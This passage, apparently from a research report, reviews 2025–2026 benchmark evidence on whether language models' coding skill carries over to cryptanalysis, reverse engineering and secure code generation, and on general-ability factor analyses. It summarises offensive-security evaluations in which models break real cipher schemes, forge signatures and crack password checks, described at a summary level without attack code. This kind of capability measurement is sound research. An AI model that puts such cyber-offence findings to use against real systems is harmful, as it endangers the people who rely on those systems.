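General coding tests offer some evidence on whether models can write bit-level code. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had medallists from international programming contests label 584 contest problems by the techniques they require. Of these, 46 were labelled as bitmasking, which means using the bits of a number to represent a set. The paper groups bitmasking with other problems that reward step-by-step logic, and models did relatively well on that group. It also compares 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, an OpenAI model,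 with those of people of similar rating. The model failed mostly because its ideas were wrong, while its implementation was comparatively good. This supports the view that writing precise code was already a strength in 2025, but only indirectly, because the logic group also covers combinatorics and much else, and bitmasking in a contest has little to do with reproducing a cipher.

### Cryptography tasks

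*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, both with and without the ability to run code. On 135 multiple-choice questions, which the models answered in text, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 97.8% right, compared with 94.1% for the best human expert. Some models still made arithmetic mistakes. One question requires the remainder of 44² after division by 187, which is 66. GPT-4.1 wrote 65 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1, and both then chose "none of the above".

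On the 150 capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, the models worked as agents that could write and run programs for up to 100 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, solved 56.0% within three attempts. Human experts averaged 81.2%, though on only 100 of the tasks. Slips in arithmetic were probably not the main cause of this gap, because the models could run code to do the calculations. The researchers judged that the models did well on familiar weaknesses and badly on tasks that called for advanced mathematics, such as those based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The models also tended to apply known attack patterns where the problem needed fresh analysis.

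By July 2026, newer models had moved well past this. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) collects 191 real cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in four competitions that the US standards institute NIST held to choose new standards. None of the weaknesses were planted. An agent receives a scheme's source code and must submit an attack script, which the evaluators rerun with fresh secrets. If the script only has to tell two cases apart, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

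Practical attacks on 49 of the schemes were already in the literature. The table shows the share of these that each model broke in at least one of two runs, and the share it broke of the full-strength versions of the other 142 schemes. Most of those full-strength versions have no published practical attack.

| Model | Schemes with known practical attacks | Other schemes at full strength |
|---|---|---|
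| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 8.9% |

The models may have remembered some of the published attacks. To check this, Fluri and colleagues examined AIMer, a signature scheme whose efficient attack appeared in May 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. Several models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5, broke it under the easier conditions, so memory does not explain all of the results. None broke it under the hardest conditions, and none used the published paper's main method. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes three of the five models, but the scoring is automatic, which leaves little room for favouritism.

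On most of the known-weak schemes that a model failed to break, it had found the right weakness, and often the intended attack, before it ran out of time. Sometimes it tried to recover the full key when forging a single message would have been enough, and sometimes it handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. Opus 4.8 did the latter on a weakened version of SIMON, a cipher built from little more than rotations, AND and XOR. It repeatedly identified the right kind of attack and then went back to the general solver. It had no reported trouble with the bit operations.

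Some of the successes depended on reading low-level code closely. The five models together broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited bugs in the reference implementations. In one, the program confused a position in bits with a position in words and skipped parts of the message. In another, a routine returned a value that it had never set. A careless reader would miss bugs like these. Only two of the 14 breaks exploited a flaw in the design, so the full-strength results are better evidence of careful code reading than of new mathematics.

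Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes a challenge from the private set that the company used to test GPT-5.2's offensive security abilities before its release. The challenge uses an invented signature scheme, with its formulas disguised in the source code, and the solver has to forge signatures within two minutes. GPT-5.2 needed about 420 turns to solve it. By turn 21 it had worked out the formulas, identified the mathematical weakness and judged that the necessary computation was feasible. It spent the remaining roughly 400 turns getting a poorly documented piece of research software to compile and run fast enough.

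Earlier models had stopped at different points. OpenAI's o1 labelled the computation impossible in the time allowed. GPT-5 identified the mathematical structure but also labelled the computation infeasible. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max usually found the weakness but then failed to build a working program. Irregular chose the case to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often the model solves such tasks. But it suggests that by late 2025 the slow part of a hard cryptographic task could be ordinary software engineering, which general coding progress should improve.

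### Reverse engineering

Reverse engineering also tests low-level work, since the model has to recover the operations before it can write them down. CREBench, introduced earlier, tests both steps. Chen and colleagues spent about 100 hours writing and checking their own versions of its 48 ciphers, partly so that models would not recognise code from standard libraries. The weaker models' low scores on the Python code make sense, since a model can recognise a cipher from a few constants but has to get every operation right to produce a working copy.

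*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses smaller puzzles, compiled programs that accept only the right password, file or serial number. Twelve were newly generated, each from 17 to 54 lines of source code. Models had five minutes, standard analysis tools and three submissions per task. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7, and Kimi K2, an older open model, solved 5. GPT-5.5 missed only one task, which was among the six harder ones. It therefore solved all six easier tasks, including a password hidden by XOR and rotation and a serial number computed by mixing 32-bit values. The serial number task required a program that worked for unseen user names, so GPT-5.5 had to recover the calculation and not just one answer.

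The models did much worse on eight public puzzles written by hobbyists. GPT-5.5 solved three, Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. One of the eight is a plain XOR puzzle, but many of the others are much larger programs or involve less predictable logic. The low scores may also partly reflect the five-minute limit, which is very short for models set to reason at length, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were.

A larger study with a finer measure locates the difficulty more exactly. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, gave nine Claude and GPT models 88 reverse-engineering challenges from capture-the-flag collections. Besides counting flags, they recorded which of eight stages each attempt reached. Four of the stages leave visible traces:

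- inspecting the file;
- disassembling or decompiling it, which turns machine code back into something readable;
- building a program that computes the answer;
- submitting the correct flag.

The other four stages require understanding the program: following its branches, spotting the central transformation, naming it, and stating the conditions that a correct input must meet. The researchers used a language model for most of these judgements and did not show it whether the attempt had succeeded.

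Solve rates ran from 44.7% to 62.4%. On the harder challenges, the agents usually recovered the program's structure and then stalled at the stages that required understanding it. More time or money helped little. When the researchers raised the spending limit for attempts that had reached it, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of those and GPT-5 solved 10%. They conclude that the models lacked competence rather than resources, but that may be too strong. The retries covered only about 30 failures per model, and the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested kept gaining from larger budgets on capture-the-flag tasks. The judging model also mostly erred by failing to credit understanding that a human expert had seen, which makes failures of understanding look somewhat more common than they were.

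GPT-5.3 Codex, the only model in the study that specialises in code, captured the fewest flags but reached the largest share of stages. In the attempts that Benkraouda and colleagues read, it used the tools well and wrote working scripts, then failed to turn them into an answer. A good deal of its deficit in flags seems to come from stopping early. Codex gave up voluntarily in 98% of its failures, and when the researchers told it to persist, it solved about 15% of the tasks it had failed. That would lift its solve rate to roughly 53%, in the middle of the field. Other models also gained from second chances, so part of the deficit may be real, which would be some evidence that skill at code is not enough.

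Decompilation could replace some of the reading. According to *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), most systems that use language models for this either translate machine instructions directly into C or clean up the output of a conventional decompiler. The weak point is checking the result, because code can compile without doing what the original did. If a model writes a signed comparison where the original was unsigned, the code still compiles but behaves differently for large numbers, perhaps exactly where the vulnerability was. A thorough check has to run both versions on many inputs, and evaluations have often used only projects that already have test suites for this.

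### What still limits models that have tools

Bit arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle for a model that can run code and check the output. The 2026 studies report that models fail to understand a program, choose a feasible method or finish a working script, but they report hardly any failures caused by a wrong XOR or a lost bit. This considerably weakens the first argument for the separate-skill view. GPT-5.2 can misjudge the parity of five bits in text and still defeat an invented signature scheme, because it runs code to do the calculations for the scheme.

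The evidence is somewhat indirect because none of these benchmarks counts bit-level errors separately, and a missing mask may well be why some of the scripts never worked. A clean experiment would have the same model compute the output of one unfamiliar cipher in text, then with code and known test values, then with code but no test values. The difference between the last two would show how much the model depends on checking its work.

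That dependence matters in practice because low-level work can't always be checked. Someone analysing a device's firmware without the device may be unable to run the program, and then has to rely on a reading of its byte order and number widths. Searching a large codebase for vulnerabilities involves thousands of integer comparisons, far more than an agent will test one by one, so the model judges most of them by reading. The OpenBSD flaw was of this kind, and the Mistral code model in Fort's test misread it. In such cases, whether a model notices a problem still depends on its own grasp of 32-bit arithmetic.

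## Whether models that write better code also write more secure code

A model with a weak grasp of 32-bit arithmetic can also introduce flaws into new code when it writes integer comparisons. But many flaws in generated code occur simply because the model leaves out a precaution that a security-minded programmer would take, such as removing line breaks from a user's input before writing it to a log. If security follows from general coding ability, models should leave out fewer of these precautions as they get better at ordinary programming, even without security training.

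### Measuring the gap

Researchers compare coding ability with security by running two sets of tests on the same program. CWEval, the benchmark behind most of the results below, has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The task has security implications that the description does not mention. One set of tests checks that the function works, and the other runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. The tasks cover 31 kinds of weakness from the CWE, a public catalogue of common software flaws.

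Func@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes the functional tests. Func-sec@k is the chance that at least one passes both the functional tests and the security test. Both scores use the same formula as pass@k, the HumanEval measure. The functionality-security gap is func@k minus func-sec@k. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a func@1 of 0.94 and a func-sec@1 of about 0.66, so its gap is about 0.28. This means that about 28 of every 100 programs it writes work but contain the weakness that the task was testing for.

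The meaning of the gap depends on k. Suppose only 5 of a model's 100 programs for some task are secure. The model scores 0.05 at k = 1 but 0.97 at k = 50, because a random half of the programs will almost always include a secure one. The score at k = 1 measures how often a developer would get a secure program from a single request, while the score at k = 50 is closer to a measure of whether the model can produce a secure program at all.

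### Seven model families over three releases

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study of how the gap changes. It tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, while those from Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The study covered three successive releases from each family and included a smaller, cheaper model wherever the developer offered one. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in all.

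The table shows how many percentage points the gap for each family's main model changed between the oldest and newest of the three releases. It gives figures only for statistically significant changes.

| Family | Change at k = 1 | Change at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | −5.0 | not significant |
| Z.ai | −4.6 | −7.7 |
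| Moonshot | −3.7 | not significant |
| Google | not significant | −10.7 |

Every family narrowed its gap for at least one value of k, but none closed it. Among the newest main models, the gap at k = 1 ranges from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study makes 28 such comparisons, counting the middle releases, so one or two could look significant by chance. Moonshot's small change is therefore less certain than the changes at OpenAI and DeepSeek. At k = 50, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened at the middle release and then narrowed.

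Code from Google's models became more secure, while the gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 stayed almost the same. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 and the gap went from about 0.31 to 0.28, so func-sec@1 must have risen from about 0.38 to 0.66. No other family gained as much security at k = 1, but functionality rose almost as much. The share of working programs that are insecure shows the improvement more clearly than the gap does. It fell from about 45% (0.31 out of 0.69) to about 30% (0.28 out of 0.94), so a developer who keeps only the programs that work is less likely to end up with a vulnerable one.

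Because the study compares releases, it cannot show exactly what caused the improvement. Reasoning may have helped, since the newer Google and OpenAI models reason before answering and the oldest did not. But it is not the whole explanation, because the gap also narrowed among the DeepSeek models, none of which reasoned first. Size is not the whole explanation either, because the gap at k = 50 shrank by 11 points between DeepSeek V3 and V3.2, which are equally large. Developers may have trained their models on secure code without saying so. They may also have trained on CWEval itself, which is older than most of the models, although that would not explain why some weaknesses persist.

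The most persistent weaknesses are log injection, where an attacker slips forged entries into a log, and a similar flaw in the headers a web server sends. Nearly every model in every family still produces them. Cross-site scripting, where an attacker's input runs as a program in another user's browser, is more common in some families than in others. OpenAI's main model no longer makes this mistake on the CWEval tasks, while Qwen's models always do.

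Some weaknesses got worse in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never left an integer overflow in its working code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any other model of its generation. More sophisticated code can also introduce flaws. In one task, older models wrote code that searched for a piece of text literally. Code from the newest main Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models treats the text as a search pattern instead, so an attacker can supply a pattern that takes the computer a very long time to process. Several kinds of weakness were tested in only one or two tasks, so a single reversal is weak evidence. Still, the results as a whole fit an uneven carryover of ability better than a general rise in security.

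*Smarter, but Not Safer*, a smaller study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, found a similar pattern on the same benchmark. It tested twelve models, four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with k = 10. The gap narrowed by 21.6 points, to 10, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, and by 12.9 points, to 17.7, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama's gap did not change significantly and ended at 25.2 points. The abstract calls the proprietary models' improvement marginal, which is accurate only for the change from the first version to the second in each series, when the gap narrowed by less than five points. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so its lead did not come from longer thinking.

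Cannavale and colleagues took Llama's standstill as a sign that open-weight models in general were stagnating. The larger study contradicts this, since the gap narrowed in all five of its open-weight families.

### Why Veracode finds almost no progress

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) concludes that gains in general capability do not automatically transfer to security. The company has tested over 100 models in four rounds. On average, they wrote secure code in 55% of tasks in the first round and 56% in summer 2026. Size made little difference. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and smaller ones 51%. Models built for coding averaged 51%, one point below general-purpose models.

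Veracode sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about generated code, and it graded the programs with its own scanner. But the design of its test explains most of the disagreement with the CWEval studies. Veracode uses 80 tasks, 20 for each of four weaknesses. Models usually avoid SQL injection, where a user's input changes a database query (83% of programs pass), and outdated encryption (87%). They usually fail on cross-site scripting (15%) and log injection (12%). A model that always avoided the first two weaknesses and always failed on the other two would score 50%, and six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%. The average can't rise much further unless models improve on cross-site scripting or log injection. CWEval covers many more weaknesses, including several on which models have improved.

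The two tests also measure different things. Veracode scans programs for insecure patterns without running them, and doesn't check whether they work. Func-sec@k counts only programs that work, so it rises when a model becomes a better programmer, even if its working programs are no more likely to be secure. That explains only part of the rise in CWEval scores, because the share of working programs from Google's models that are insecure also fell.

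Veracode averages the scores of the models current in each round, while Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each model with its own predecessors. If new developers enter with weaker models, Veracode's average can stay flat even as every model family improves. However, the best score in Veracode's series has not risen recently either. GPT-5.5 led in summer 2026 with 68%, below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini reached the year before.

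Veracode attributes the failures on cross-site scripting and log injection to an architectural limit that more training data will not remove. It argues that a model completing a single function cannot see whether a variable contains text from a user. That may be true of some of its tasks, which deliberately included few obvious hints. But CWEval's tasks also involve single functions, and OpenAI's main model learned to avoid cross-site scripting there. The limit may depend more on how much information the task provides than on the design of the models.

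The two sources largely agree about size and specialisation. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, at k = 1, the gap did not differ significantly between Qwen's large models and compact versions with an eighth to a sixteenth of their parameters. In other families, the smaller model sometimes did worse. Overall, the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the nine comparisons that showed a significant difference. Qwen 3 Coder, a large model specialised for programming, was clearly the least secure of Qwen's three main models on six of the 16 weaknesses that the team examined most closely.

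Researchers at Meta found that models that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023, *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*). They searched open-source projects for insecure code, then asked seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families to write code for the same places. On average, the models suggested insecure code 30% of the time. The researchers suspected that models that learn more from existing code also learn more of its insecure practices.

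That explanation is plausible, but the method exaggerates the pattern. Bhatt and colleagues measured programming skill by how closely a model's code resembled the original, which contained the insecure practice. A model that reproduced the original word for word would have received the highest score for quality and failed on security. Even if the pattern was real in 2023, it no longer holds across releases. In all seven families that Santos de Moura's team followed, the newest main model writes working and secure code more often than the oldest one did.

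### Missing ability or unprompted behaviour

None of the results so far come from models that were told to write secure code. A model may therefore fail because it lacks the knowledge to prevent a flaw, or because it does not apply that knowledge without being asked. What the failures imply about its other security skills depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

Small differences between programming languages suggest that much of the problem is habit. In a group of CWEval tasks that involve checking the digital signature on a login token, 73% of the working Go programs had the weakness being tested for, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs. Python's library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will read a token, so almost every program names one. In another task, the prompt imports an unsafe Python tool for reading data files, and most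 programs use it. The models do whatever is easiest, so the security of the result depends largely on the library's design.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models have security knowledge that they fail to use. Its method, BRACE, requires no training. One model reads the programming task and lists weaknesses that could arise. BRACE looks these up in the CWE catalogue and adds the official descriptions and remedies to the prompt. The same model or a second one then writes the code.

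Six open-weight models writing C++ and Java produced safe programs 52.6% of the time when given a general instruction to write secure code, and 92.6% of the time with BRACE. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote safe code only 21.8% of the time when security wasn't mentioned. The general instruction alone raised this to 84.3% and BRACE raised it to 95.4%, so most of the improvement in these stronger models came from the general instruction.

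Two further experiments by Xu and colleagues show that the guidance worked mainly by identifying the relevant weaknesses. With four of the open-weight models, the safe rate was 91.2% when BRACE chose the weaknesses and 44.2% when the researchers picked them at random from the same catalogue. The rate was still 88.0% when the guidance gave only the names and catalogue numbers of the relevant weaknesses, without advice on preventing them, so the models could evidently apply the remedies without being given them.

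However, the safe-code rates come from a small language model the researchers trained to tell safe code from unsafe code. It agreed with human judgement on 84% of 142 generated programs. Some of the tasks also ask for a dangerous function by name, so the low rate without guidance is partly due to models following the request. Tests of the code itself show smaller gains. On CWEval, with ten attempts per task, the open-weight models produced a working and secure program in 49.7% of tasks without guidance, 61.9% with the general instruction and 69.6% with BRACE.

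The guidance slightly reduces functionality. On the same tasks, the share with at least one working program fell from 81.1% to 78.9%. In a harder test, Google's Gemma 4 31B had to write complete server applications. With BRACE, the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 62.0%, while the share that worked and were secure rose from 33.8% to 42.2%. Gemma 4 31B also supplied the list of risks in this test, so the improvement did not depend on help from a stronger model, although the catalogue provided the remedies.

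Models can learn to think about security without a reminder, as four did in *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 1,327 ordinary Python problems whose solutions might contain a security weakness. They had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solve each problem with instructions to consider the possible weaknesses first. They then trained the four models on R1's reasoning and answers, but left out the instructions.

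The strongest of the four models, QwQ 32B, wrote working and secure code on CWEval 62.2% of the time after training, up from 48.2%. Among its working programs, the secure share rose from 57.5% to 87.5%. These figures imply that the share of programs that worked at all fell from about 84% to 71%. The gap between the share that worked and the share that were also secure narrowed from about 36 points to 9, but nearly half of that narrowing came from writing fewer working programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems, QwQ 32B's score fell from 59.4% to 52.6%. One of the other three models also lost about seven points there, while two gained slightly.

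Reminding a model to write secure code can also make it worse at general coding problems. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from 73.1% to 69.0% on LiveCodeBench when the prompt included such a reminder, although the problems had nothing to do with security.

Wang and colleagues used SecPI to train QwQ 32B on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, and also on reasoning that QwQ 32B had produced itself. Training on its own reasoning raised its rate of working and secure code from 48.2% to 56.8%, so the model learned to do without being asked what it could already do on request. The gain was larger with DeepSeek R1 as the teacher, which suggests that QwQ 32B also lacked some knowledge.

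### How far this bears on attack

A secure-coding test measures whether a model accounts for security risks while doing another task. Someone who uses a model to find vulnerabilities tells it to look for them, so insecure code from a model is weak evidence about how well it would do at attack. GPT-5.5 failed about a third of Veracode's tasks, yet it performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

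The same model can write code with a security flaw and then fix it when asked. Xu and colleagues had four open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, write a program, audit it for weaknesses and then repair it. Of the first drafts, 17.8% were safe, compared with 54.9% of the repaired versions. The test does not check whether the audit named the right flaw, so some of the repairs may have come from generally more cautious rewriting. Nearly half of the programs remained unsafe after repair, which suggests that models of this size also have gaps in ability.

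Tests of whether a model can identify likely weaknesses are more informative about attack, because an attacker also has to guess where a program is likely to be weak. When Gemma 4 31B listed the three most likely weaknesses for each CWEval task, the list included the exact one being tested 58% of the time. This is still much easier than finding one flaw in a large codebase, because the search is already narrowed to a single function, and it involves no exploit.

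## How closely general and security test scores move together across models

Researchers can also compare many models and check whether those with higher programming scores also have higher security scores. This is difficult because developers rarely run the same tests on every model, and most tests become too easy within a few years. A 2026 model also outperforms a 2023 model at almost everything, so scores in any two fields tend to rise together, whether or not the fields share a skill.

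### One ability number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with missing and outgrown tests by placing all models and all benchmarks on one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

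$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a small range of ability.

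Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer search for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual scores. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because the method can link two benchmarks only through models tested on both or through a chain of such overlaps.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if every slope is doubled and every ability and difficulty is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

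The table below shows how the curve affects comparisons between coding and security scores. It uses the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for three real models, but the two tests are invented. Both tests have a slope of 3, and the security test is harder. The last row adds 0.55 to GPT-5's ability, the amount the best models gained per year.

| Model | Ability | Invented coding test (difficulty 2) | Invented security test (difficulty 3) |
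|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% | 1% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 70% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 26% |
| One year after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 97% | 65% |

Every number in the table comes from one ability that affects both tests in the same way. Even so, a reader could conclude from the first two rows that security ability does not follow coding ability, or from the last two that security ability suddenly took off while coding ability stood still. A security score that lags and then jumps is therefore weak evidence of a separate skill, because the security test may just be harder.

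Real scores show the same effect within a single field. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning scores 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

Ho and colleagues find that a single ability number for each model predicts most benchmark scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions account for 81% of the variation in scores on average. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. The researchers see these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images.

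A single coding benchmark can also be a poor measure of general coding ability. Ho and colleagues used the ability number to predict models' time horizons on software tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR, and it accounted for 85% of the variation. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted the horizons less accurately than assuming that every model had the average horizon, although this test covered few models. A weak correlation between SWE-bench and a security test might therefore reflect peculiarities of SWE-bench.

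Cybench, the collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, is the only dedicated security test among the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, so the good average fit could hide a poor fit for security. But because the index barely depends on security results, researchers could use it as an independent measure of general ability and check how much of a security score it predicts.

### Evidence for a general factor

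A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked for one in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The benchmarks included two coding tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, as well as Terminal Bench, where models work at a command line. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the researchers found no need for a second.

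Each test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. LiveCodeBench has a loading of 0.926, so the factor accounts for 86% of its variance. The average share across the ten tests is the reported 75%.

If only the factor connects two tests, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For LiveCodeBench and Terminal Bench, the predicted correlation is 0.926 × 0.834, or about 0.77. A security test with an assumed loading of 0.8 would correlate with LiveCodeBench at about 0.74 even if security and coding had nothing in common beyond general ability.

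Greg Burnham found a similar pattern in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only just larger than the components that appear in random data. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating a computer and carrying out long tasks, and low if they did well at video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

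Ho and colleagues describe this second component as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. This description is loose, since SWE-bench Verified is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights. Offensive security work also involves operating a computer through many steps, so security scores might partly track this component. If so, coding and security scores could be linked as much by skill at working as an agent as by knowledge of code.

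Burnham offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. Models may have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers work to improve because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. He takes the second component as slight evidence for many abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

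The factor may also partly reflect size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that standard factor analysis doesn't account for model size, which researchers can choose. Because larger models do better on nearly everything, he argues, the method extracts a dominant "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters. In his own statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on other benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws did.

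In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities behind benchmark scores, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They chose one in which each answer depends on general ability and on a second factor specific to the benchmark. General ability rose very consistently with model size, regardless of who submitted the model or how they had tuned it, but the benchmark-specific factors did not all rise with size. Once the researchers had allowed for general ability, improvement with size on one benchmark was sometimes accompanied by worse performance on another.

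If security tests have the same structure, a larger model would gain on them through its general ability, while whatever is specific to security could rise, stay flat or fall. None of these analyses can settle which it does, because they contain almost no security data:

| Analysis | Data | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Cybench only |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | None |
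| Epoch AI (Burnham) | Benchmarks created since 2023 | None among those with the largest weights |
| Kearns | Reasoning and language puzzles from the Open LLM Leaderboard | None |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | None |

Even the number of factors depends on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one.

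A general factor may not cover a kind of test that was left out of the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from human psychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one part, a set of abstract picture puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Security tasks are much closer than picture puzzles to the tests behind the factor, since they involve text, code and a command line. A fairly high loading therefore seems likely, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

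Little data is available for measuring how closely general and security test scores move together. Haznitrama and colleagues treat 100 models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis, but the public set of task-by-task Cybench results from Zhang and colleagues covers only eight. Cybench has also become too easy for the best models. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview essentially reaches the top of its scale, so the benchmark can no longer separate the models that matter most for forecasts. Newer collections, such as those in Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks, the Cyber-ECI, are better suited to measuring this relationship.

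### Why a high correlation can mislead

Benchmarks correlate strongly even across fields. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, with no separate category for security, and compared how they rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. A correlation of about 0.7 between a coding test and a security test would therefore not show any special link between the two.

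Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Almost any two benchmarks will rank GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the same order. Rankings can differ more when the models tested were all released within a short period. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* describes a related problem, in which an attempt to group benchmarks by content grouped them by release date instead, because the date determined which models had been tested on each one.

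To find out whether coding has its own link to security, researchers need to compare models of equal overall capability. A partial correlation does this statistically. Let r be an ordinary correlation, and let c, s and g stand for coding, security and overall capability. Then

$$r_{cs \cdot g} = \frac{r_{cs} - r_{cg}\, r_{sg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cg}^2)(1 - r_{sg}^2)}}$$

Suppose that coding and security correlate at 0.90, coding and overall capability at 0.92, and security and overall capability at 0.90. These figures are invented. The formula gives

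$$\frac{0.90 - 0.92 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.92^2)(1 - 0.90^2)}} = \frac{0.072}{0.171} \approx 0.42$$

The numerator subtracts 0.828, the correlation that overall capability would produce by itself, leaving 0.072. The denominator rescales this to allow for how little variation remains in either score. The result is the correlation between how far each model's coding score lies above or below what its overall capability predicts and how far its security score does.

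A partial correlation of 0.42 means models that are unusually good at coding for their general level also tend to be somewhat better at security. This link is much weaker than the 0.90 correlation suggests. In this example, overall capability alone accounts for 81% of the variance in security scores. Adding the coding score raises that to about 84%, so a forecaster who already has a good general index would gain little from also using coding benchmarks.

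The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If security correlated with overall capability at 0.85 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.57. At 0.95 it would be 0.21. A few odd results can easily cause differences of that size. With 20 independent models, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.42 runs from about −0.04 to 0.74, which includes zero. Many published models are not independent, either. Hardy and colleagues note that modified versions of a few base models make up a large share of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

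The partial correlation also depends on which index of overall capability is held fixed. Most general indices include coding tests, so holding one fixed removes part of the coding ability under study and makes the partial correlation too low. A noisy index makes it too high, because some general ability remains in both scores. An index built from many benchmarks, but without any coding or security tests, would reduce both problems.

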